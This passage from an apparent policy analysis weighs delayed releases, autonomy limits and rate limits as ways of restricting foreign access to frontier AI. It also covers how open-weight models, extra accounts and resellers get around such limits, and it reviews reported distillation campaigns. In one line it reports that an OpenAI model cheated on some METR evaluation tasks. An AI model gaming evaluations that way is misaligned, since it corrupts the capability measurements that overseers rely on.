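The AI Futures Project warns that only some of the model's settings rest on data and the rest are intuitive guesses. Its forecasts have also shifted quickly. In the first three months or so after the model came out, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, moved his median date for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises the model for relying too heavily on the length of tasks that AI can complete. Changing one setting, which governs whether that length grows faster than exponentially, could move the predicted date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

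The later rows are more doubtful than the first because in them AI goes from automated coding to superintelligence in eleven months. With the settings chosen by Eli Lifland, another of the forecasters and one of the model's makers, that step took less than a year in 26 percent of the model's runs. Lifland's own estimate was 30 percent. He therefore thought the progress behind the dramatic figures for 2029 was less likely than not, even once coding had been automated.

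The first row may also come too late. METR's October 2026 assessment of Anthropic implies that AI had already raised the company's pace of progress to about 1.7 times its earlier level. The forecast path doesn't reach 1.7 until early 2028. The two measures differ, because METR looked at how fast benchmark scores rose and the forecast is about software research. Even so, a provider setting a lag today shouldn't count on two more years of slow progress.

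### Fixed and variable lags

A fixed lag is easy to write into a contract, but how much it restricts the recipient depends on how fast AI improves, which neither side knows when they sign. On the path above, a three-month lag agreed in June 2028 would at first reduce the recipient's research speed by less than a third. Eight months later, the same lag would reduce it by nearly nine tenths. A provider that fears a rival might welcome this, but the recipient would probably feel that the agreement had lost most of its value.

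A variable lag could keep the effect steadier, but of the two obvious ways to set it, one shrinks the lag over time and the other lengthens it. If the provider promises the recipient at least half of its own research speed, the lag would be six or seven months in mid-2028 and only about four weeks by February 2029. By then the recipient would have an uplift of 42, which is what a restricted tier is supposed to prevent. If the provider instead never gives the recipient a model with an uplift above 3.3, the lag would be zero in August 2028, six months in February 2029 and nine months in May. It would keep growing by a month every month, which amounts to a freeze.

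A ceiling on uplift seems better for a rival, since the provider cares about what the rival can do as well as about staying ahead. For an ally, a constant ratio between the two sides' uplift is easier to defend. Either approach requires measuring uplift regularly in a way both sides accept, and even Anthropic's own indicators lag.

Setting the delay in model generations instead of months would avoid the need to measure uplift. Anthropic released Fable 5 in early June 2026, Fable 5.1 about twelve weeks later and Fable 5.2 about ten weeks after that. A recipient one generation behind would have waited between two and three months each time, and the wait would have shortened as releases came faster. However, the provider decides what counts as a new generation. It could release several small updates between two big improvements, or save up its improvements for one large release. Whether the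 contract used months or generations, the provider could also shorten the delay for a recipient that met its commitments.

### What the recipient's economy loses

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025), the best recent series on paid work, measures how often AI agents complete freelance projects that clients had paid for at least as well as a human professional. The best agent scored 2.5 percent in October 2025. By mid-2026, Fable 5 had reached 16.1 percent, according to the Center for AI Safety, about double the score of the next-best model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reported 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2 in November, against about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

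At this rate of improvement, even a short delay leaves a recipient far behind. A recipient that waited six months after public release would get Fable 5 on December 9, 2026. It could then complete about 16 of every 100 such projects, while a customer with full access could complete 41. Before that date its best model would score about 8 percent at most, so its success rate would roughly double that day and then stay the same until Fable 5.1 arrived in March. With a twelve-month delay, the recipient's success rate would be between 2.5 and 8 percent. The choice of models also matters. Based on the November scores, a customer with immediate access to every model except Fable 5.2 would have had about half the success rate of one with full access.

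The index does not measure national income. It covers work that people can do remotely and hand over as a finished project, which leaves out most of what nurses, builders and farmers do. The score also does not count the hours that a failed project may still save, or the hours that may be wasted on checking it. Work that AI can do cheaply also tends to fall in price, and then adds less to measured income. Between June and November, the best score rose about two and a half times, while no country's income grew by a similar amount.

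Firms also take time to adopt new tools. A hospital that needs a year to approve an AI system would lose little if the newest model arrived three months late, because it would still be introducing an older one, but a software company that competes with American firms could lose customers within weeks. A delay therefore mostly harms the industries that adopt AI fastest. Software is one of the main ones and is also the industry closest to AI research, so the provider can't easily use a delay to slow AI research without also harming software companies.

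### The ceiling set by open-weight models

A tier whose model is worse than the best open-weight model offers almost nothing, so closed models' lead over open-weight ones sets a maximum length for any delay. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) has the newest estimate of that lead. Raschka took the best open-weight model's score on a broad index of benchmarks and looked for the first publicly available closed model to match it. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and Fable 5.1 had reached its level 93 days earlier. The lead had been 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on November 4, and it grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open-weight model.

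This autumn, a customer on a two-month delay would have received Fable 5.1 on November 1, only three days before anyone could download a model that matched it. The customer would not receive the next upgrade, Fable 5.2, until January.

Epoch AI averaged over these fluctuations. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, it took the best open-weight model and found the latest date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. The average gap between the two dates was four months. It rose to six when Epoch required the open model's central score to be higher than the closed model's, not just within the margin of error. Epoch thinks its method may understate the gap, since closed laboratories do not release all of their best models and open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers work harder to raise scores on the public ones.

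Tests by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, support the point about private benchmarks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, probably the best open-weight model when it came out in June, was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. Its developer, the Chinese company Z.ai, had placed its coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. GLM-5.2 scored 75 percent on a public coding benchmark, fairly close to Opus 4.8's 87. But on CAISI's private test, in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent, Opus 4.8 scored 61 and Mythos Preview scored 80. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, similarly found that open models were four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones.

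The gap also varies with the kind of work. Using METR's data, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models lag closed ones by about 4.4 months in the length of task they can complete. It adds that either kind can handle tasks of less than eight hours, so many ordinary users would notice little difference. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a gap of six to seven months in cyber capabilities in October 2026. According to Import AI's *Open vs closed gaps; Kimi K3; Demis' big policy plan* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute had earlier found a gap of four to seven months on narrow cyber tasks, down from six to ten through most of 2025, and a somewhat larger gap on long simulated attacks.

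Open models may find it harder to match the best American models on long tasks because one failed step can stop the rest. In *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), UK AISI and CAISI tested how far models could get through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K3, reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. AI research also consists of long chains of dependent steps, so open models may trail by more in research than the broad indexes suggest. The provider would then have more uplift to withhold.

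A recipient's alternatives to a delayed model also depend on which models it is willing to use. Some governments will not use a Chinese model in a hospital or a ministry. According to Raschka, the best American open-weight model in December was Amazon's Ergo, whose score Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. A delay can therefore set back a recipient that refuses Chinese models by at most about six months, instead of three.

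If the contract counts the delay from public release, the longest usable delay is about three or four months for a recipient that will use any open-weight model, and about six months for one that will use only American models. Private benchmarks would justify about two more months for long software projects. If the contract counts from the provider's first use, and public release comes three to six months later, the limits rise to roughly six to ten months and nine to twelve months, respectively.

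A twelve-month delay after public release is longer than all of these ranges. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the frontier within a year. By the time the delay ended, the recipient might already be able to run an equally capable model on a good gaming computer.

Hosting and lower prices could keep a tier attractive slightly past the ceiling. Large open-weight models need expensive hardware, and CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on data-centre chips that many recipients don't have. Recipients of a hosted tier would use the provider's chips instead. But other companies also rent out open models, often cheaply. In a Mozilla comparison, one open model scored two points below Fable 5 on an index in September, at 30 percent of the price. To win customers with an older model, a provider would probably have to cut its prices too.

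The ceiling could also rise if open-weight developers lost access to closed models. In June Anthropic accused the Chinese company Alibaba of trying to extract Claude's capabilities through almost 29 million exchanges. If this kind of distillation helps open models keep up, delaying their developers' access would widen the gap, and the provider could then set longer delays for everyone else. Delaying their access would work only if those developers could not use somebody else's account.

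### Scoring a three-month delay

In early December 2026, an ally that will not use Chinese models and receives each American model three months after public release can choose between Fable 5.1 on the restricted tier and Ergo without a deal. A customer with full access has Fable 5.2 by then.

| | Full access: Fable 5.2 | Tier: Fable 5.1 | Outside option: Ergo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on Raschka's index | 368 | about 337 | 323 |
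| Remote Labor Index, percent | 41.3 | about 27 | about 16 |
| Research uplift, forecast for June 2028 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 1.5 |

The figure of 27 comes from assuming that the best score on the Remote Labor Index grew at a steady percentage rate between Fable 5 and Fable 5.2. The figure of 16 comes from assuming that Ergo does as well on freelance projects as Fable 5, which it matched on the broader index. Nobody has measured the research uplift of these three models, so the last row uses the forecast for June 2028, which gives 2.8 for the newest model, 2.0 for a three-month-old one and 1.5 for a six-month-old one. Those levels are too high for most recipients today, but the share of uplift removed depends only on how the three numbers are spaced.

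The tier removes 0.8 of the 1.3 that full access would add to research speed, so S is about 0.62. For value, the Remote Labor Index gives a K of 0.43 and Raschka's index gives 0.31. S + K is therefore between 0.93 and 1.05, which makes the delay about as good as rationing full access. Ordinary users and AI researchers get the same older model, so a delay can hold back researchers more than ordinary users only if the newest few months of progress matter more to research than to other work. In late 2026, progress was fast in both research and other work.

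A delay looks like a poor trade for an ally with a small laboratory. If full access raised the ally's research speed from 1.10 to 1.25, the delay would remove about 0.09 of that 0.15 gain, and the ally would lose more than half of the extra economic value.

The delay scores better if research accelerates as forecast. With the February 2029 figures, S rises to 0.93, and if K stayed the same, the sum would be between 1.24 and 1.36. But K would probably change, because AI that could match top experts at nearly every cognitive task would be worth far more to the rest of the economy than the model from three months earlier. A recipient on a three-month delay would therefore lose more value as well as more uplift.

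## What changes when the recipient's model may not work alone for long?

A limit on autonomy, unlike a delay, gives everyone the current model but requires a person to step in at short intervals. The limit would hold back AI research more than ordinary business only if research depended more on long stretches of unattended work.

### Five kinds of limit

The provider could cap how long the model runs without human input, or require a person to approve certain steps. It could take away tools such as a web browser, forbid teams of agents, or offer only a chat window in which the model can write code but not run it.

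Whether the provider can enforce any of this depends mostly on who runs the software around the model. A model only produces text. It becomes an agent when someone adds a scaffold, a program that, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, gives the model tools and manages the interaction. The scaffold sends the model a task, and the model replies with, for example, a command that runs a test. The scaffold runs the command and returns the result so the model can produce the next step, and this cycle repeats, perhaps hundreds of times.

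The provider can run the scaffold for its own coding product and stop a job at any time. API customers usually run the scaffold on their own machines, so the provider sees only a series of short requests and can't easily tell whether a person or a program sent each one.

| Limit | When the provider runs the agent | When the customer runs the agent through an API |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on unattended time | Provider stops the job | Customer's program opens a new session and pastes in notes from the last |
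| Human approval | Provider can demand a click, but not attention | Customer's program sends the approval |
| Fewer tools | Provider removes them | Customer's program runs the commands that the model writes |
| No teams of agents | Provider allows one job per account | Provider can limit simultaneous requests, but customers can open more accounts |
| Chat only | Provider offers nothing else | Provider has to withdraw the API |

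A customer can also replace the human supervisor with an open-weight model. The open model reads what the frontier model has done and writes the next instruction, so the work continues without a person. Supervising in this way takes much less skill than doing the work.

To stop recipients from running the model unattended, a provider could withdraw the API, tie each session to a named person and refuse instructions that arrive faster than anyone could read the output. But it would then lose every customer that builds software on the model, such as a bank that checks thousands of documents overnight. A cap on total use is easier to enforce because the provider doesn't need to know who or what is sending the instructions.

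### How long a task can a model complete?

A two-hour limit could mean two hours of running time or work that would take a person two hours. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. At four times human speed, an agent could finish a job that takes a person eight hours in two hours of running time.

METR measures an AI agent's task horizon in human working time. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task, usually with the same instructions and tools as the agent, and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it lacks reliable timings and uses experts' estimates. Each agent tries every task six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the task's length. The 50 percent horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts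 a 50 percent chance of success. The 80 percent horizon is defined the same way and is shorter.

Success is less evenly spread across tasks than those percentages suggest. GPT-5 had a 50 percent horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the best models had a horizon of around 110 minutes and that this had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. A limit of two human hours would barely have restricted those models. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that by February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. A fixed limit, like a fixed delay,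 therefore becomes stricter as models improve.

The 80 percent figures are much lower. METR's first estimates for Opus 4.6 were 14.5 hours at a 50 percent success rate and 63 minutes at 80 percent. The 50 percent figure fell when METR corrected a modelling mistake that had noticeably raised recent models' results; the fix lowered them by up to 20 percent (METR, 2026). A firm that needed a job done right four times out of five would have had to check on Opus 4.6 after about an hour anyway, so a two-hour limit would have made little difference.

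METR has had trouble measuring later models because its test contains few long tasks. Only 5 of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, and METR calls any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also cheated on some tasks in June. Its horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded those runs, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust. The human timings also add error. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis, found that a systematic error in the timings could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, although the doubling time hardly changed.

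A provider might try to avoid having to enforce a cap on a strong model by offering a model with a short time horizon instead. The horizon would be a poor guide to how much weaker that model was. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, while the increase in difficulty from 30 minutes to 5 hours is much larger.

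Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's tests in November (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that they added much longer tasks and some that require judgement. One of these tasks was to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the models' designs useful.

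Models' time horizons seem to be far shorter on everyday work than on tests. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared figures from inside OpenAI and Google with estimates based on METR's data for the same models. At 80 percent success, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's real figure and 41 times Google's. Naam's other comparisons imply a real horizon of about 12 minutes at OpenAI. Some of the gap may come from vague or impossible requests, which METR designs its tasks to avoid. At a lower standard of reliability, agents can do much longer jobs. Without human help, OpenAI's agents completed 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. But they failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models.

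If researchers already have to step in that often, a two-hour limit would have little effect on their work today, but the effect would grow as agents become reliable enough to leave alone.

### How much work do people delegate?

Ordinary users also delegate long tasks. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) studied Codex, the company's coding agent. By May 2026, 70.2 percent of sampled individual users had given it at least one task that would take a person more than an hour, and 25.6 percent had given it one that would take more than eight hours. These figures count users, so someone who delegated one long task counts as much as someone who does it every day. A model estimated the task lengths.

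Agent use is growing fastest among people who are not software developers. Between August 2025 and early June 2026, the number of these users rose 137-fold among individual Codex users and 189-fold among users in organisations. At OpenAI itself, the average lawyer or recruiter now produces more than 85 percent of their AI output with Codex rather than ChatGPT, though OpenAI is not representative of most law firms.

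In its June Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) compared similar work in its chat products and in Claude Code, its coding agent. A blog post typically took 13 rounds of conversation in chat and a single prompt in Claude Code. People gave Claude Code more freedom than the chat products. About two thirds of the difference came from delegating more within the same kinds of tasks, and the rest came from doing different kinds of work. A customer limited to chat could therefore still get the blog post, but would spend more time on it.

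Delegated work is probably worth more than the average conversation. Anthropic found that people gave the model most freedom on outputs that used the most computing, such as apps and websites, and that work associated with better-paid occupations also used more computing. In interviews for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies said the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around AI. A company can't reorganise very far if an employee must supervise every agent.

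None of these sources separates the commercial value of delegated work from that of conversation. A reasonable guess is that delegated work accounts for a third to two thirds of the value for firms that use AI heavily, and the share is growing.

### Ten handovers

Suppose a software job would take a skilled person 20 hours, and a limit on autonomy splits it into ten pieces, each worth two hours of human work. After each piece, an expert spends 15 minutes on a handover, checking the result and setting up the next piece. The expert spends 2.5 hours on the job instead of 20, so 87.5 percent of the time saving remains. These figures are invented, but the percentage depends only on the length of a handover relative to a piece. With 15-minute handovers, half-hour pieces would halve the saving, and 15-minute pieces would eliminate it.

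The handovers require judgement because METR's long tasks don't split neatly into independent parts. Its typical example is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what was tried last. A firm with no such expert could have an employee click "continue" ten times. If each piece is right 90 percent of the time and nobody catches the mistakes, all ten will be right only 35 percent of the time. The firm may end up with software that doesn't work and lose the whole saving. A model with no limit would also make mistakes, but it could keep testing its work and return to an early error without being told to.

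The 87.5 percent compares the tier with using no AI at all, so it is not K. Suppose a job takes one hour of a person's time with full access, 2.5 hours with the tier and 4 hours with an open-weight agent that has no limit on working alone. Compared with the open-weight agent, full access saves 3 hours and the tier saves 1.5, so K is 0.5. If a laboratory spends half of its research time on jobs like this and the rest waiting for chips, S is 0.53. For a skilled user, this version of the tier is therefore about as good as rationing full access. If the open-weight agent also needed only 2.5 hours, the tier would be worth nothing.

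### Do ordinary businesses lose more than laboratories?

The example suggests that an autonomy limit would hurt ordinary businesses more than skilled AI laboratories. Anthropic's study of expertise in coding sessions provides some evidence for this. Novices' sessions ended in verified success 15 percent of the time, compared with 28 to 33 percent for people with at least intermediate expertise. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up with no code written 19 percent of the time, while everyone else did so 5 to 7 percent of the time. More handovers would give novices more chances to get stuck, though the study did not test any autonomy limit.

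However, "expertise" in that study meant knowledge of the task, not of programming. An accountant who knows which rules a script must enforce counted as an expert. Many businesses therefore have the people they need for work in their own field. Peter McCrory, an Anthropic economist, made a similar point in Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026), saying that whether a quick research overview creates any value depends on the user's ability to evaluate it. Firms that use AI for work none of their staff understand, such as a small clinic that wants its own booking system, would lose the most. The limit would hardly affect a shop that uses AI only for emails and short questions.

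Laboratories have many people who can judge a model's work, and a better model helps them even when they work alongside it. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a script for fine-tuning (further training an existing model). METR randomly assigned them either Fable 5 or Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour results, a speed-up of 1.8 times. METR counted only active human time, so the agents may have done useful work unattended, and a strict cap on such work could have reduced the gain.

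Researchers already interrupt their agents often. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. An approval rule adds little burden if it applies at points where a researcher would have stepped in anyway.

Laboratories can also write their own scaffolds. Most businesses can't, but they could buy one from a software company, and competition would probably make it cheap. The provider could ban such products, but it would find it easier to cut off a company that advertises one than a laboratory that uses a private script, so stricter enforcement might still mainly affect ordinary businesses.

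### Research with thousands of agents

The comparison changes if AI research comes to depend on thousands of agents working in parallel. At four times human speed, an agent finishes a piece of work that would take a person two hours in 30 minutes. In eight hours it finishes 16 pieces, and handing them over takes four hours of an expert's time. An expert who did nothing else all day could therefore supervise only two agents, and a laboratory would need 500 experts on every shift to keep a thousand agents busy.

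The leading laboratories already exceed that ratio. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that interactive agents at the company were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. Even non-technical employees there would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce, so staff build tools to monitor the agents. If each handover needed a person, the limit in the example would already slow both companies down. A looser limit of two hours' running time would let one full-time supervisor handle eight agents, which is enough for today's ratios but far from enough for thousands of agents per researcher.

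This is a strong argument for autonomy limits against a rival with large laboratories and enough chips to run that many experiments. It matters much less for a small laboratory with few chips.

A large laboratory would also adapt to an autonomy limit. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model in August for security reasons, the computing power it gave to training experiments on Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent in a week. Extra work on other models offset about 85 percent of the decline. A laboratory with limited access could similarly give its long jobs to an open-weight agent and save the provider's model for the hardest parts. The quality of its work would fall somewhat, but it would not have to hire 500 supervisors.

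A ban on teams of agents would affect some ordinary businesses too. An insurer might use a thousand agents to process a thousand separate claims. Each claim is a short task, but the insurer could not assign a person to supervise every agent without losing most of the benefit.

### S and K for limited autonomy

The ranges below are judgements for late 2026, as no trial has compared full access, a limited agent and an open-weight model.

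| Version of the tier | S | K |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on each session, with the API left open | 0 to 0.2 | 0.8 to 1 |
| Agents run only by the provider, with handovers by verified people | 0.3 to 0.8 | 0.2 to 0.6 |
| Chat without code execution | 0.6 to 0.95 | 0.1 to 0.4 |

The first version changes little once customers have software that handles the handovers. Until then, K could be well below 0.8 for firms without experts. The third version probably removes the most research uplift, but many recipients would prefer an open-weight agent that can run its own code. For them, S would be 1 and K would be 0.

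The second version is the serious candidate. A central guess is 0.55 for S and 0.4 for K, which makes it about as good as rationing, but the sum could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 1.3. The low end is more likely for a small laboratory in a country where many firms lack technical staff. The high end requires a rival whose research depends on large numbers of agents and a provider that can ensure a person does the supervising. That kind of research may arrive soon. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's October assessment found no bottleneck that would stop AI from speeding up research further. It is less certain that the provider can verify supervision, because an open-weight model good enough to write the next instruction can already take the person's place.

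## Can rate limits slow research without starving ordinary use?

A provider that can't tell whether a person is supervising an agent can still measure how much the agent uses. Rate limits cap that use and leave the recipient with the current model and all its features. They also work for customers whose contracts stop the provider from keeping their requests, because the provider only has to measure usage. A laboratory with thousands of agents uses far more than an office with the same number of staff, so in principle a cap could hold back the laboratory without limiting the office.

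### What a provider can cap

Rate limits are usually set in tokens, short pieces of text that average about three quarters of an English word. Models process and generate text in tokens, and providers charge by the token, so a token cap tracks the provider's costs fairly closely. Many languages take more tokens than English for the same text, so an equal cap gives their speakers less. A cap on requests, like the 50 a day that Google once allowed on its free API, is cruder because one request can contain a short question or a whole book.

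Agents use far more tokens than people who chat, mostly because they process the same text repeatedly. A model retains nothing between steps, so the scaffold sends it the job's history each time. An agent that takes 1,000 steps in a day and processes 100,000 tokens of history at each step uses 100 million tokens, though it may generate only a million. A laboratory could halve the total by sending a shorter history, with some loss of quality.

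The provider could instead cap how many requests a customer runs at once. Someone working with one or two agents would not notice, while a laboratory could no longer run thousands. An insurer with a thousand claims to process would have to work through them in batches, which is slower but often tolerable.

A rate limit could also cap how fast the model writes. People read about five tokens a second, so a model that wrote 20 a second would stay ahead of most readers. But many models now write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer, and at 20 tokens a second, 6,000 tokens of reasoning would take five minutes. A laboratory could make up for slow agents by running more of them, except where each step depends on the last.

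The period over which a limit applies also matters. A monthly limit lets a laboratory use its whole allowance on one large job, while a per-minute limit would slow a bank that checks all its documents at night.

### Country, firm or person

The provider could cap use per country, per firm or per person. Suppose a country has 20 million workers who each use 200,000 tokens a day, for a total of 4 trillion. It also has a laboratory that runs 5,000 agents, about as many as 1,600 researchers would use at the ratio of agents to staff that OpenAI reported in August. At 100 million tokens per agent a day, the laboratory needs 0.5 trillion, or 12.5 percent of what the workers use. The token figures, the number of workers and the size of the laboratory are invented.

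If a national quota of 4 trillion tokens is just enough for the workers, the government can still supply the laboratory by giving it priority. Each worker's allowance would then fall by 12.5 percent, to 175,000 tokens. People would drop their least valuable uses first, so the country would probably lose much less than 12.5 percent of the value of the workers' use.

A tighter quota makes things worse. If the provider allows only 2 trillion tokens, the laboratory still gets its 0.5 trillion and the workers get 37.5 percent of what they need. S is 0 and, if value is proportional to tokens, K is 0.375. Random rationing, where S + K is 1, would be far better. To hold the laboratory to half its agents, the provider would have to cut the quota to 0.25 trillion, a sixteenth of what the workers need. The government could still give all of that to the laboratory, leaving the workers none.

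A state could favour its AI laboratory when dividing up a national quota, but how much this matters depends on the country. It doesn't arise in a state without a laboratory. A quota would limit research more in a small state with a large laboratory. If that state had 500,000 workers, its economy would need only 0.1 trillion tokens a day, and a quota of that size would let the laboratory run at most 1,000 agents, even if everyone else went without.

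The provider could bypass the government by selling directly to firms and capping each firm's daily tokens. A cap of one billion tokens a day would limit the laboratory to ten agents, whatever the government wanted. But a firm with 10,000 ordinary workers needs two billion tokens a day, so it would lose half of its normal use.

Scaling the cap to the number of employees would solve that problem. At 200,000 tokens per employee, the large firm gets its two billion, while a laboratory with 1,600 staff gets 0.32 billion, enough for three agents. But this would hurt small firms that sell automated services, such as a start-up whose 20 employees run a booking system for thousands of clinics. A laboratory inside a conglomerate with 100,000 employees could also get around the cap, because the conglomerate could claim 20 billion tokens and give them all to its researchers, enough for 200 agents.

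Even with a strict cap, researchers could use the model about as much as office workers do, and they would save it for their hardest problems. For a laboratory that depends on thousands of agents, a reasonable guess is that a well-enforced cap scaled to headcount has an S of 0.5 to 0.8 and a K of 0.7 to 0.9, which is better than either delay or limits on unattended running. For a small laboratory that runs few agents, S might be only 0.1 to 0.3. All these figures assume the provider knows who its customers are.

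### Who is the customer?

Under a cap of one billion tokens per customer, the laboratory in the example could get its full 0.5 trillion if 500 other customers bought on its behalf. To prevent this, the provider would need checks like those banks run on business clients. It could ask who owns a company, how many people it employs and what it does, and accept payment only from an account in the company's name.

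AI companies have been adding checks of this kind mainly where they suspect abuse. Anthropic reported in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) that it had tightened verification for educational accounts, security researchers and start-ups, the routes that fraudsters used most. By September, it could require proof of identity from users who showed signs of reselling access or connecting from an unsupported country, according to its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). A customer cap would need broader checks, because every business would have to pass one before it received a large allowance.

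Resellers make rate limits harder to enforce. Cloud companies sell other developers' models alongside their own services, and aggregators offer many models through one API. If the provider sees only the reseller's account, it can't distinguish one large customer from a thousand small ones. It would have to make resellers check their own customers, then add up each customer's use across all channels. Competing providers would also have to pool their counts, or a laboratory could take a billion tokens a day from each of them. In a joint advisory in September, reported by MeriTalk, three US security agencies said that Chinese AI companies had spread their activity across model providers, cloud platforms and aggregators.

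A reseller may also work for the laboratory. Anthropic says the Chinese developer MiniMax set up a resale service through a shell company with no obvious link to its owner, and that the service offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. A good ownership check might have exposed the link to MiniMax. Ownership checks don't stop the use of stolen credentials, because the real customers they belong to would pass, and they wouldn't help much if a legitimate company quietly sold its unused allowance.

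### How distillation works

Volume limits also restrict distillation. In distillation, a developer sends a large set of questions and tasks to a strong "teacher" model, saves the answers and trains a weaker "student" model to produce similar ones. The teacher can also grade the student's attempts or write practice problems for it. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

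The teacher model's reasoning is especially useful because it can show the student model how to reach an answer as well as what the answer is. American companies therefore hide or summarise much of their models' reasoning. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* warns that extracting this hidden reasoning can help others reproduce a model's capabilities.

American complaints about Chinese developers go back to at least 2024, when Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API, according to Just Security. OpenAI began raising the issue privately soon after DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025, according to the Taipei Times (2026). OpenAI told a congressional committee in a February 2026 memo, quoted by The News, that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs from OpenAI's models for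 distillation. Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 requests to its Gemini model, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*.

Anthropic's figures are much larger. In February it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of having more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September it described campaigns by seven Chinese developers. For May to July, it attributed over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba and over 23 million to Moonshot. It attributed 12.1 million to DeepSeek over 14 days in July. It also said Alibaba had used Claude to build training infrastructure and study new model designs, which is ordinary research uplift.

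### How good is the evidence?

Most of the evidence comes from companies that compete with the accused. Anthropic says it identified the developers with high confidence from technical records, but outsiders can't check most of those. OpenAI blamed people working for Moonshot for the core of a July campaign but published no technical evidence for this, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026). Some support comes from other sources. Toner (2026), a researcher on US-Chinese AI competition who once sat on OpenAI's board, told the Senate there was "strong evidence" of distillation by Chinese companies. The September advisory, as reported in Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026), named six companies and said the Chinese government was probably aware of what they were doing.

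The accused companies have said little. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Reuters about OpenAI's memo, and TechInformed found that none of the three companies accused in February had replied by the time it published. Alibaba had not responded to the Chinese newspaper Global Times when it published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) in June. The article quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called distillation a common industry technique and accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". Anthropic's September report also named SenseTime.

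The Chinese government first replied directly in July, in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026). The ministry said that the accusations lacked evidence and applied a double standard, since many American companies had distilled Chinese models. It also pointed to the very short interval between American and Chinese releases, apparently as a sign that Chinese developers don't depend on copying. That argument is weak if Anthropic is right that MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

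None of these accounts shows how much the Chinese models improved. According to ASIS, a White House memo warned that distilled products could appear to match American ones on selected benchmarks. Open models' weaker results on private tests fit that warning but could have other causes.

### Would a cap stop it?

A national quota would not slow research without starving ordinary use. If an average exchange takes 10,000 tokens, counting question and answer, Alibaba's busiest day of nearly 3 million exchanges used about 30 billion tokens, or 0.75 percent of the daily quota in the example. The whole campaign from May to July would have used about nine hours' worth of the quota.

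A cap on each account would also have done little, because many of the campaigns split their requests among thousands of accounts. The last column below comes from dividing the companies' own figures.

| Reported campaign in 2026 | Exchanges | Accounts | Per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models, July 24–25 | 16,000 | 4,000 | 2 |
| Claude, Moonshot, ten days | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 6 |
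| Claude, Xiaomi, 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | over 1,500 | 13 |
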